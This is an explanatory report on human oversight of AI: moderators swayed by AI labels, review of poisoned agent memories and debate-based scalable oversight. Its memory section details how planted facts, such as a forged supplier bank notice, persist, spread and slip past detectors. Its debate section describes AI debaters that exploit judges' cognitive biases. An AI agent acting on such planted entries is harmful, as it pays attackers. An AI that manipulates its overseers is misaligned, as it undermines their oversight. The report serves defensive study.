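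The moderators saw the headlines again in the same session, so we don't know whether the protection lasts for weeks. They also rated the accuracy of every headline on first reading, which is more demanding than the occasional accuracy question that Lin and colleagues recommend. The experiments measured belief, not decisions to remove posts. A moderator might half believe a claim but still remove the post because it clearly breaks a rule.

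### How far a suggested label moves people

The moderator also sees the AI's label. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of such labels on 410 online workers doing a different task that required similar judgement. In the main experiment, people read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and chose which of 20 themes applied to each.

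Five people labelled each excerpt. Some groups worked without suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form. The last row gives GPT-4's F1 score, the measure used for the persuasion detectors, with the majority's choices counted as the right answers.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
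|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of the five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score (plain-text suggestions) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

People who saw suggestions felt more confident, but they did not work faster or do better on simple questions that checked whether they understood the task. Agreement rose sharply, but there was no sign that they were more accurate.

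The study can't rule out an improvement, because the excerpts had no agreed right answers. With 20 themes, some people may have overlooked one until GPT-4 suggested it. The majority applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them. Someone would have to reread those excerpts to find out which count was more accurate.

The last row of the table shows a separate problem. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, but it seemed much better when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against people who had seen those labels. A platform would overestimate its screening model in the same way if it tested the model against the decisions of moderators who had seen its verdicts. If the platform then trained the next model on those decisions, it could also pass on the old model's errors.

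### One suggestion or several arguments

How an AI presents its answer also matters. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people in Germany report illegal posts in a mock social media feed. Participants chose which law each post broke, as someone might when reporting under the EU's Digital Services Act. One group saw a single law suggested by the AI with a short reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no AI.

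Each person with an AI received correct help on one illegal post and incorrect help on another. When the AI was wrong, 46% of people chose the right law with the single suggestion, compared with 74% with the arguments. When it was right, 86.7% did so with the single suggestion and 82.0% with the arguments, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these results mean that people would choose the right law more often with the arguments if the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven. The arguments also took longer to read. When the AI was right, the median time per decision was 236 seconds with the arguments and 204 seconds with the single suggestion.

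Plausible errors, where the AI favoured a closely related law, did the most damage. Similarly, people checking emissions tables missed most of the errors they could spot only by applying a rule. A deceptive post may well lead to plausible errors, because its author wants it to look like something the rules allow.

The participants were ordinary users choosing between laws, so the percentages may not apply to trained moderators. The researchers also wrote the AI's errors themselves. If a deceptive post had misled the AI, the post would have supported the AI's wrong argument.

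### What happens with working moderators

The best evidence that professionals can resist a wrong label comes from Calabrese and colleagues. They had 25 Snapchat moderators each judge 2,400 posts for hate speech. A third of the posts came without an explanation, a third with the policy rule they supposedly broke, and a third with the offending words highlighted and tagged. In each set of 800 posts, 80 broke no rule, so any explanation shown with them was wrong.

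The highlighting saved the moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or about 7%, but neither kind of explanation significantly changed their accuracy, even on the harmless posts. By contrast, Calabrese and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues which observed that wrong explanations could change online workers' minds about whether a post was hateful.

Experience or inattention may explain the difference. In a survey after the experiment, 92% of the moderators said they had ignored the policy rules or looked at them only when in doubt. Inattention doesn't explain the result for the highlighting, though, because 60% said they had used it consistently. Nor does professional experience always prevent people from deferring to an AI. The Greek teachers studied by Goulas and colleagues deferred to a harsh AI even when marking work in their own subject.

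A more serious limit is that every wrong verdict in the Snapchat experiment accused a harmless post, so the experiment didn't test the error that the attacker with the bank notice wants, which is clearing a harmful post. Models in the code review experiments checked reassuring claims less than alarming ones, and the moderators might also have done worse with false clearances.

Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, examined real decisions on ten comments from the news site AOL. The AI first published each comment or held it for approval, and then a professional moderator made the final decision. The moderators blocked three comments that the AI had published and published one that it had held. They didn't approve everything the AI did, but ten comments chosen as examples of bad behaviour can't establish how often moderators overrule it. The study also had no comparison group of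 moderators working without the AI.

Barnoy also analysed the answers of 863 registered users who judged the same comments without seeing either decision. They agreed with the AI 65% of the time and with the professionals 54% of the time. People can therefore agree with an AI without being influenced by it, simply because they would allow the same comments.

Wikipedia offers a way to separate the two. Its software scores how likely each edit is to be damaging and highlights edits whose scores pass certain thresholds. Edits just above and just below a threshold are almost equally likely to be damaging, but only those above it are highlighted. Community Data Science Collective's *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* measures the effect of this highlighting from the jump in moderators' actions at the thresholds.

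A platform with similar thresholds could look for such a jump in its own records, without planting any posts. But a flag also draws attention to an edit, so a jump wouldn't prove that moderators judged flagged edits more harshly once they had read them.

Average comment quality is less informative about manipulation. Rajadesingan (2026), in *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation*, found little overall change in the quality of published comments after *The New York Times* began using AI to help moderate them. A few well-written deceptive comments would hardly affect that average.

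### Why agreement is a poor measure of quality

Moderation teams often have two people judge the same post and treat their agreement as a sign of quality. People who work independently disagree a lot about such posts. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), annotators labelling German TikTok content for hate speech reached an agreement score of 0.43 to 0.49, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs agreed more than 90% of the time on clear-cut topics but only 56–69% on contested ones.

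A manager who wanted to raise those figures could do so by showing every moderator the same AI suggestion. Suppose two moderators and the AI each judge 80% of posts correctly, and their mistakes are independent. When the moderators see the AI's suggestion, each follows it three times in four and otherwise decides alone.

| | No suggestion | Same suggestion shown to both |
|---|---|---|
| Each moderator is right | 80% | 80% |
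| Both are right | 64% | 73% |
| Both are wrong | 4% | 13% |
| They agree | 68% | 86% |

Agreement rises by 18 points, but neither moderator becomes more accurate. If the team sends disagreements to a senior moderator, that person now reviews 14% of posts instead of 32%. But the share of posts that both moderators get wrong, and that nobody reviews again, more than triples.

When a post has fooled the AI, each moderator's accuracy falls to 20%, because they follow the wrong suggestion in three cases out of four and make their usual mistakes in the rest. Moderators still agree 68% of the time, the same as without the AI, but nearly always on the wrong answer. The agreement rate alone would therefore show nothing unusual about these posts.

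Statistics that correct for chance, such as the score in the TikTok study, don't solve this because they account for two people giving the same answer by luck, but not for both having copied it. The person running the review also commits correlation neglect if they treat the moderators' answers as two separate opinions.

### Changes a moderation team can make

Accuracy prompts have the most direct evidence because Lin and colleagues tested them on working moderators. A platform could ask "Is this claim accurate?" when a moderator first sees a claim, even if the moderator is checking for something else, such as spam. The prompt protects against the effect of repetition, but moderators still need outside evidence to find out whether a claim is true, such as a claim that a supplier has changed banks.

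**Hiding the model's verdict** has only indirect support. The Snapchat moderators were about as accurate without explanations as with them, and only slightly slower than with highlighting. The platform would also have to hide less obvious clues. If a queue contains only posts the AI flagged, the moderator knows the verdict without seeing a label. Mixing in some posts that the AI cleared would make the queue less revealing, but moderators would have more to read. Where moderators need help with complicated rules, giving them arguments for several options may be safer than making one suggestion, but the evidence for that comes from ordinary users.

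In a **blind second reading**, another moderator judges a random sample of posts without seeing the AI's verdict or the first moderator's decision. No study here tested this as a safeguard in a working moderation team. The closest evidence comes from Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, in which comparison with a group that worked without suggestions showed how far the suggestions had moved everyone else.

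The team should compare how often each set of moderators matches the AI. In the invented example, moderators who saw the AI's suggestion would match it 92% of the time, and those who didn't see it would match it 68% of the time. The gap measures the AI's influence but doesn't show which group is right, so someone with better evidence still has to settle the disagreements. The sample must include posts that the AI cleared, or it will miss the attacks that worked best. Even then, a random sample may contain hardly any successful attacks, so the team also needs to plant posts for which it already knows the correct decision.

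A blind reader can still believe a deceptive post, since hiding the label leaves the direct route open.

The case for **rotating moderators away from repeated claims** rests on the illusory truth effect, but none of these studies tested rotation. It would limit how often each person reads the bank notice, although it would expose more people to it and might break up teams that have learned to recognise a particular scam. Moderators could also make a single decision for a group of near-identical posts. That would cut repetition much further, but one wrong approval would leave every copy online, so a second moderator should review large groups without seeing the first decision.

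## Reviewing an agent's stored memories

A moderator who wrongly approves the forged bank notice leaves a false post online. If a reviewer approves the same claim in an AI agent's memory, the agent may pay the attacker every month until the supplier complains.

### How an agent's memory works

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so agents rely on separate software to store notes. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five such systems, which all follow the same cycle. Before a session, the software searches the notes for anything related to the task and adds the best matches to the user's request. After the agent does the task, the software turns a record of the session, including the emails and web pages the agent read, into new notes.

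The systems differ in what they keep. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from the session. A-MEM saves the session as a note, links it to related notes and can revise older ones as new material arrives. Letta gives the agent a small core memory that it sees in every session and an archive that it searches. Memora links facts to records of the sessions they came from. Yang and colleagues show a case where Memora's search didn't select the poisoned record, but Memora retrieved it anyway through its link to a harmless fact.

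A reviewer who approves a note can't assume that its wording will stay the same, or that the agent will see it only when it looks relevant.

### Why poisoned entries are hard to judge

In the invoice example, the entry might read "Supplier has changed banks. New account ends 4471, verified." This is the simplest form of the relayed route, because the reviewer sees only the agent's brief summary and not the page it came from.

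*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model condensing its notes can lose track of the source and rewrite something an outsider wrote as if it were part of the user's own history. The reviewer might look for support in the agent's other notes and find the same account number there. If all those notes came from the supplier's website, the reviewer has counted one source several times.

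Notes can lose conditions as well as sources. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker plants a document describing a temporary payment procedure for a supplier, valid until 30 June. The agent stores the procedure without the date, then follows it on 13 July and pays an obsolete account. A reviewer comparing the note with the document would find everything in the note accurate, and would have to notice that the date was missing.

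An entry may also have no effect for a long time. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reports that a false memory can go unused and then resurface in several later conversations. A month of normal behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the memory is clean.

Automatic detectors have trouble with the same entries. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent agents emails with false information, such as a claim that a colleague's address had changed. Across 16 scenarios, the agents stored the attacker's material about 98% of the time, and a later, innocent request set off the attack about 60% of the time. The researchers then had a ChatGPT model check the emails for prompt injection. It flagged 85% of those written as orders but only 6% of those written as polite requests or, like the bank notice, as facts.

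### How one entry persists and spreads

Yang and colleagues measured what happens after a single poisoning. They gave agents sequences of ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging. In the first session, they added the attacker's text to one thing the agent read, and the attacker had no further contact with the agent. Each attack had a goal, such as sending $10 to the attacker's account.

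The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks. Another model had reworded the attacks to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | Attack stored | Later tasks where the agent retrieved it | Later tasks where the agent carried it out | Sequences with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
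| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

Without the rewording, agents carried out the attack in 8–21% of later tasks, and at least once in 15–46% of sequences.

A reviewer checking the session in which the attack arrived would often have found nothing. With A-MEM, the agent carried out the reworded attack in 19% of those first sessions, but it did so at least once later in 71% of sequences. With Graphiti, the figures were 4% and 30%.

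The poison also spread into other entries. Yang and colleagues distinguish *persistence*, where the original entry comes back, from *propagation*, where the software writes the poison into new entries or into older, harmless ones. Propagation can happen when an agent follows a stored instruction and then records what it did. When agents retrieved a reworded attack, the retrieved material included at least one of these later entries in 37–63% of cases, depending on the system.

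Yang and colleagues suggest that several copies of an instruction can make it look like an established requirement or a precedent. A human reviewer could draw the same conclusion. Notes saying that the agent paid the March and April invoices into the new account look like a track record, but both payments relied on the forged notice.

The attacks were weaker when the agent started with notes from about 50 harmless conversations. It then carried out the attack in 0–5% of later tasks, which still affected 45% of sequences with Memora, though none with Letta. These results compare whole systems that retrieve different amounts of text, so they can't show which design choice matters most. The attacks also targeted particular actions, and a false fact might spread differently.

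### Thirteen planted rules

Human reviewers caught every planted memory that reached them in *VerificAgent*, a test by a team at Microsoft. The team's agent practised on 50 tasks in Word, PowerPoint and Excel, and a language model updated a list of lessons after each one. Experts then corrected or deleted wrong entries and froze the list so the agent could no longer change it.

Most of the wrong entries they describe were honest mistakes, such as a keyboard shortcut that didn't work. A reviewer could test these in PowerPoint within seconds. For one of the two models tested, the unchecked list raised the success rate on 36 PowerPoint tasks from 25% to 47%. The experts' corrections raised it to just over 50%, a gain of about two more tasks.

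For the security test, the team gave the agent 60 harmful instructions, one per trial, in an ordinary chat message. Two automatic filters ran before human review. One condensed the session record to the changes that mattered for the task, and the other discarded phrases that would alter the agent's behaviour. Thirteen instructions got through both filters, and human reviewers removed them all.

By the earlier sample-size formula, catching 13 out of 13 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 21%. The team don't state in their main text how many reviewers took part or whether they knew about the planted instructions. Reviewers who knew would probably have been more alert. The team also don't give a false rejection rate, so the reviewers may have deleted useful entries too.

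The test also counted an attack as stored only if the entry was within two single-character changes of the original instruction or a paraphrase of it by the same measure, and the team describe the 13 as verbatim or nearly so. The test could therefore have counted a harmful rule as blocked if the software had stored it in quite different words, whether or not a reviewer later caught it. Memory software routinely rewords what it stores, so this could matter a great deal.

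The published examples were also blunt. One was an instruction never to ask permission before deleting old file versions, and another was a rule that persistent services should run with maximum privileges. A reviewer can reject these without looking anything up, because they are bad rules in almost any office. But a reviewer can't tell from the text alone whether a factual claim like "New account ends 4471" is true. The test therefore gives some reason to trust reviewers to reject dangerous instructions, but little evidence of how they would handle plausible false claims.

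### Seven hours of checking a day

The same team built a tool to make checking faster. It highlights phrases that a model probably made up, and lets the reviewer accept or edit an entry with one click. Experienced reviewers had needed about 60 minutes to check a list of 50 entries in a spreadsheet, or 72 seconds per entry. With the tool, they needed about 7 minutes, or 8.4 seconds per entry.

The team warn that a deployed assistant may produce thousands of memory events a day. Suppose an accounts department's agents write 3,000 entries a day. Checking them would take 60 hours at 72 seconds each, or seven hours at 8.4 seconds each, which is one person's whole working day without a break. In eight seconds, a reviewer can read the entry about the new account, but can't find the supplier's contract or make a phone call.

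The team measured only time, so we also don't know how accurate the faster reviews were. Highlighting could help reviewers find errors in the marked phrases while making them less careful with the rest. Developers who started from GPT-4's code review mostly looked at the lines it had pointed to, and reviewers of memories may do the same.

This is a particular problem for planted facts. The tool looks for things the agent made up, but an agent that records a forged notice is accurately reporting what it read, so the tool may well leave the entry unmarked. A company can measure the effect by planting the same false entries for two groups of reviewers, one with highlighting and one without, and comparing how often each group misses the entries the tool didn't mark.

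A better use of seven hours is to check fewer entries properly. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 entries affect who gets paid, where information goes or what the agent may do without asking. Five minutes of outside checking for each would take five hours. The remaining two hours would cover a random sample of 100 other entries at 72 seconds each. Even if the whole sample were clean, up to 3% of the other entries, or nearly 90, could still be bad. The sample can show that the selection is missing many bad entries, but it would probably miss a lone poisoned entry.

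### Tools that choose what people check

The selection could start when the agent writes an entry. Torres and colleagues built AM-Sentry, in which a language model scores each proposed entry and fixed rules decide whether to store it. One version multiplies a score for the type of entry by a score for how doubtful its source is, and rejects the entry if the result reaches 0.6. Instructions score 1.0 for type, contact details 0.1 and facts 0. Under this rule, a false bank account filed under contact details could not score above 0.1, even if it came from an unknown sender.

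The strictest version also checks whether an entry contradicts other memories and whether anyone could verify it. With three of the four models tested, it let through about 15% of the attacks written as facts or polite requests, but with the fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B, it let through 77%. Torres and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the defence.

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from harm that someone has already noticed. It replays the harmful task with one retrieved memory removed at a time to test whether the harm disappears. It also checks for entries that contradict similar ones, then combines the scores from both checks to rank the suspect memories.

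In the researchers' tests, poisoned memories made an agent give wrong answers to questions containing the word "food", or buy a particular brand for someone who wanted a toothbrush. When 15–20% of the entries were poisoned, deleting the entries ranked most suspicious cut the attack's success rate from 50–83% to 0–10%. Deleting the same number at random made little difference. But the method's success depends on how it combines the scores. The other three weightings they tried left success rates of 19–43%.

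MemAudit failed when about a quarter of the entries were poisoned, with attacks still succeeding 40–87% of the time. At that level, the poisoned entries supported one another, so removing one left others to cause the same harm. A quarter of an agent's whole memory is unlikely to be poisoned, but nearly all its notes about one supplier's account could be. If the supplier takes three months to complain, the agent can keep writing poisoned notes in the meantime. MemAudit also depends on good logs, since it has to reconstruct which memories the agent retrieved for each payment.

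*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the harmful memory before the agent acts. Replaying every task would be too slow, so it uses a model trained on earlier replays to predict the results. The model estimates whether neutralising a memory would change the agent's next action, stop an attack or rule violation, or rescue a failed task.

Pan and colleagues give the example of an agent that books flights. One of its memories looks suspicious but is harmless. Another looks routine but leads the agent to send the payment and the user's login details to an attacker. A person comparing the two entries could easily delete the wrong one. The model also did worse when they removed the record of what the agent had done so far in the task, so reviewers should probably see how the agent is using an entry as well as its text.

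When Pan and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 10%, DriftGuard found 48–73% of the harmful memories. On the hardest of their three tests, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, about 41 in every 1,000 retrieved memories were harmful. At the 10% setting, DriftGuard would flag 23 of them along with 96 harmless ones. Reviewers would have 119 entries to check instead of 1,000, but they would see none of the other 18 harmful ones unless they also sampled unflagged entries.

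Pan and colleagues also lowered the threshold for flagging and had a language model rewrite the flagged memories automatically. This cut attack success from 20–77% to 3–6%. A company that does this should keep the original entries so a reviewer can see what the model changed. DriftGuard learned from replays that altered one memory at a time, so it may miss memories that cause harm only in combination.

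### Taking the invoice memory through a review

None of these studies tested a complete review procedure, but together they suggest the following steps for the entry about the supplier's new account.

1. **Keep the source with the entry.** The source label from the approval screen has to stay with the entry through every rewrite, and any note based on the entry has to inherit it. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that a memory's authority to influence actions should stay tied to its true origin for this reason. When Xu and colleagues used intact source labels to limit what an agent could do, no unauthorised high-risk action got through in their tests.

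2. **Record where the agent uses it.** *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, includes later use in consequential decisions among the things that matter about a stored memory. If the log links each payment to the notes behind it, the company can find every invoice that relied on this one.

3. **Verify the fact outside the agent's records.** The entry affects who gets paid, so a clerk calls the number in the signed contract, as for a payment. An even safer design keeps account numbers out of the agent's memory altogether, so the agent has to look them up in the payment system each time.

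4. **Give the entry an expiry date.** If the source gives an end date, the entry keeps it. Otherwise, a note about payment details might lapse after 30 days unless someone confirms it again from outside evidence. The agent's own use of the note must not renew it, or each fraudulent payment would extend its life. Expiry gives a dormant entry less time to do damage, but useful entries will lapse too, and someone has to renew them.

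5. **Remove the copies as well.** When the supplier says that it hasn't changed banks, deleting the original entry isn't enough. The company has to search for the account number throughout the memory, including summaries and the notes about the March and April payments. It also has to get the forged notice taken down or stop the agent from reading that page, or the agent may store the same claim again.

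6. **Retest the agent.** On an isolated copy that can't send money, the company gives the agent new invoices from this supplier and checks which account it proposes. One correct answer proves little, because a surviving copy may affect only a few tasks. By the earlier formula, it takes 59 correct answers in a row to show that the agent goes wrong less than 5% of the time.

The retest should include other suppliers too, because a clean-up can destroy good notes. Chen and colleagues asked agents to repair their own memories after an attack. On average, the agents removed the poison in 86.3% of cases, but they both removed it and kept all the good notes they were supposed to keep in only 56.1%. With the same model and memory system, GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, the success rate was 93% in one agent program and 24% in another, so a company has to test the combination of model, memory system and agent program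 it uses.

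## Using AI to help humans check AI

A clerk can confirm the supplier's account with one phone call, but some conclusions are much harder to check. Suppose the agent reads 3,000 pages of legal documents and emails and concludes that the supplier's parent company is now entitled to collect the supplier's payments. The clerk could take weeks to read those pages and still misread the law. Researchers are developing scalable oversight for cases like this. UK AISI describes the idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably, for example by giving them an AI assistant.

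### Consultancy, critique and debate

Researchers in this field call the reviewer a judge. In *consultancy*, one AI argues for an answer and may take the judge's questions. In many experiments, the researchers assign the answer, and it is wrong half the time. In *open consultancy*, the AI argues for the answer it chose, as an ordinary agent does when it explains a payment request to a clerk. Either way, the judge hears only one side and has to notice what the AI leaves out.

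*Critique* adds a second AI that looks for flaws in the first one's answer. It might point to a clause on page 1,412 that requires both companies to sign. The clerk still has to check that the clause exists and matters, but doesn't have to find it. The warden that Wachowiak and colleagues tested was a critic of this kind, though it looked for manipulation in a conversation instead of errors in an answer.

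In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers and the clerk picks the winner. If developers train the AIs to win, each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. In some versions, called recursive, the debaters break a complex problem into simpler ones, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras explain in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*. The clerk might then only have to decide whether a particular page has two signatures. But if the clerk gets that wrong, the wrong side can win the whole debate.

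### What debate assumes about human error

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, but the human judge still has to recognise the refutation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal proofs about debate often avoid this problem by treating the person's judgements as correct by definition. Its own analysis instead uses two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

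UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes, more realistically, that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, and that nobody knows which ones. Random errors are fairly easy to deal with. If five clerks each independently get a question wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. But a majority vote doesn't help if all five share a misconception.

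An opponent can make such an error much more common. Suppose clerks wrongly believe that any letter with a bank's stamp is genuine, and this leads them to misjudge only 1% of ordinary questions. A debater trained to win could learn to turn every dispute into a question about a stamped letter, and the clerks would then be wrong in every debate. An attacker who knows about the weakness doesn't need to train a debater and can plant a stamped letter among the 3,000 pages.

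UK AISI suggests letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule the judge on up to a share ε of questions. The claim then wins only if the argument for it would hold up even if the judge were wrong on that many questions, no matter which ones. However, someone has to choose the set of questions that ε is a share of, and the questions people normally face may be very different from those that trained debaters raise. A reader of the proposal also objected that the attacking debater could use all its overrides on the few questions relevant to the case, so that even true claims would lose.

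Debate also works less well when both AIs have read the same forgery. The AI arguing against the new bank account may have no evidence to refute the notice unless it can also see the signed contract.

### Sixteen hours of research

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which careful checking didn't make people more accurate than simply trusting the AI. The researchers gave 106 freelancers in the UK 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 had already chosen an answer to each question and argued for it, a setup called open consultancy. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%), and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

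Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They revised the estimate after reading GPT-4's answer, and again after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

Participants without this guidance got 74% of the questions right, and those with it got 73%, a difference that could be chance. Someone who accepted every answer unread would have got 75%, so on average participants must have overturned slightly more right answers than wrong ones, despite each spending around 16 hours on research.

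The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Their confidence rose when they read the answer and again after they tried to verify it. It rose less than for correct answers, so the research had some value. But several participants said they had concluded the AI was right because they found nothing to contradict it.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. That is plausible, but an unbiased person might also become a little more confident after looking for a contradiction and finding none. No group did the research before seeing GPT-4's answer, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise came from bias, or whether hiding the answer would have prevented it.

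The guidance was also mediocre. For the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was only 55%. In the first of two waves of participants, people with guidance did significantly worse than those without it (72% against 74%), possibly because they worked through the suggestions mechanically.

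### Why a human and an AI can beat either alone

An influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues had seemed more encouraging. People who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual questions and found that people who got the answer right had sent fewer messages than those who got it wrong (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6). Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. This fits a simpler strategy, in which people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

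A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without any real checking. Suppose the person knows 30% of the answers, and the model gets 70% right both on those questions and on the rest. Together they score 79%, but the person catches none of the model's errors on the questions they don't know. If the model comes to know everything the person knows, the advantage over the model alone disappears.

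The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. The pattern also didn't appear in a second task, about long stories that people had no time to read in full. In that task, people could rarely have known the answer themselves.

Recchia and colleagues had also run a preliminary experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5. The model alone got 75% of the questions right. People who could chat with it freely got 69%, significantly less. Others, who also saw the model's arguments for both answers in a kind of one-round debate, got 73%, not significantly different from the model alone.

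Recchia and colleagues caution that their results concern simple methods, two-choice questions and non-expert judges, and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. The main experiment could reliably detect an improvement of about 8 points but might have missed a smaller one. Both models are also old. But the experiments provide a useful minimum standard for checking methods, which should do better than accepting every answer from an AI that chooses which answer to give.

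### What debate adds for human judges

Much of the earlier evidence for debate came from experiments in which the AIs could read a story that the judge couldn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the researchers used this setup and assigned the sides. Debate beat consultancy. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, whereas making consultants more persuasive reduced it. With stronger AI judges, accuracy under debate reached 75.6%, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge.

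The best recent evidence from human participants comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The 507 people in the study chose between two statements about scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror molecules. They then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and chose again. Here, too, the researchers assigned the sides, so the consultant defended a false statement half the time.

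| What participants did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate before a discussion with two AIs | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. That group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its improvement may have been a return towards 50%. But accuracy also rose after the debate in the three groups that began at about 50%, so the low starting point probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

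The advantage over consultancy is less certain. The percentages imply about 90 people in the main debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. The groups' final scores differed by 9 points, with a margin of error of about 15.

Combining several people's judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all participants. An organisation could send the less confident verdicts for further checking, though almost three-quarters of verdicts fell into that group.

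A judge who accepted everything the assigned consultant said would score 50%, so this kind of consultancy is easy to beat. If the AI had chosen its own answers, accepting them would probably have worked much better. The AI judges in the same study got about 80% of the questions right without debate or any instruction to hold a particular belief. People who had read a debate would have done better by copying the answers of one of those models, provided nobody had tampered with it.

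Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which a scalable oversight method had beaten open consultancy. Carro and colleagues' experiment doesn't fill that gap, because the AIs didn't choose their sides.

### When a debater uses rhetoric

Carro and colleagues told the AIs which statements to defend, but did not tell them to exploit particular weaknesses in human judgement. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave AIs that instruction in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Their 369 participants each read a debate about a detective story, in which one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had one side use anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length.

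These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI model, so the same techniques might have less effect in debates not selected this way. Just 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side.

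People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Order may not explain the whole gap. The study used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder.

Participants who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive or opportunity. Better judges may focus on physical evidence anyway, so telling everyone to do so might not help as much. Still, a clerk judging a debate about the supplier's parent company could reasonably give more weight to a signed document than to an account of why the company might have reorganised.

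### A critic that can agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared open consultancy with a version that adds a critic. In both, one AI chose an answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle and defended it, and a weaker AI judged whether the answer was right. In the second version, the critic could agree or disagree with the answer before the weaker AI judged it.

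The critic improved the judge's performance in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the judge approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often, with little change in how often it rejected right ones. A single critique did as well as a longer exchange.

In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judge also tended to summarise the critic's view instead of checking it. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests that a company could measure whether the critic is better than the clerk at spotting errors, and whether the clerk verifies what the critic reports.

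The judges here were AIs, so this isn't direct evidence about people. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. A clerk needs a critique they can check quickly, such as "the clause on page 1,412 requires two signatures", rather than "I disagree with the agent", which only gives them another opinion to weigh.

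### When approvals become training data

Developers often train models on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. A wrong approval can therefore affect later answers as well as the one under review.

In the earlier example, the agent proposed paying the attacker's account on 200 of 1,000 invoices. Suppose the clerks also review the other 800 payments, wrongly reject 5% of them, and correctly approve the remaining 760. If the company trains its next agent on every payment the clerks approved, the result depends heavily on the miss rate.

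| Miss rate | Wrong items approved | Correct items approved | Wrong share of approved data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| 60% | 120 | 760 | 13.6% |

Without review, 20% of the data would be wrong, so even the weaker review removes some errors. But the remaining errors are the ones clerks find convincing, so the same clerks would miss most of them again if they checked a sample of the data.

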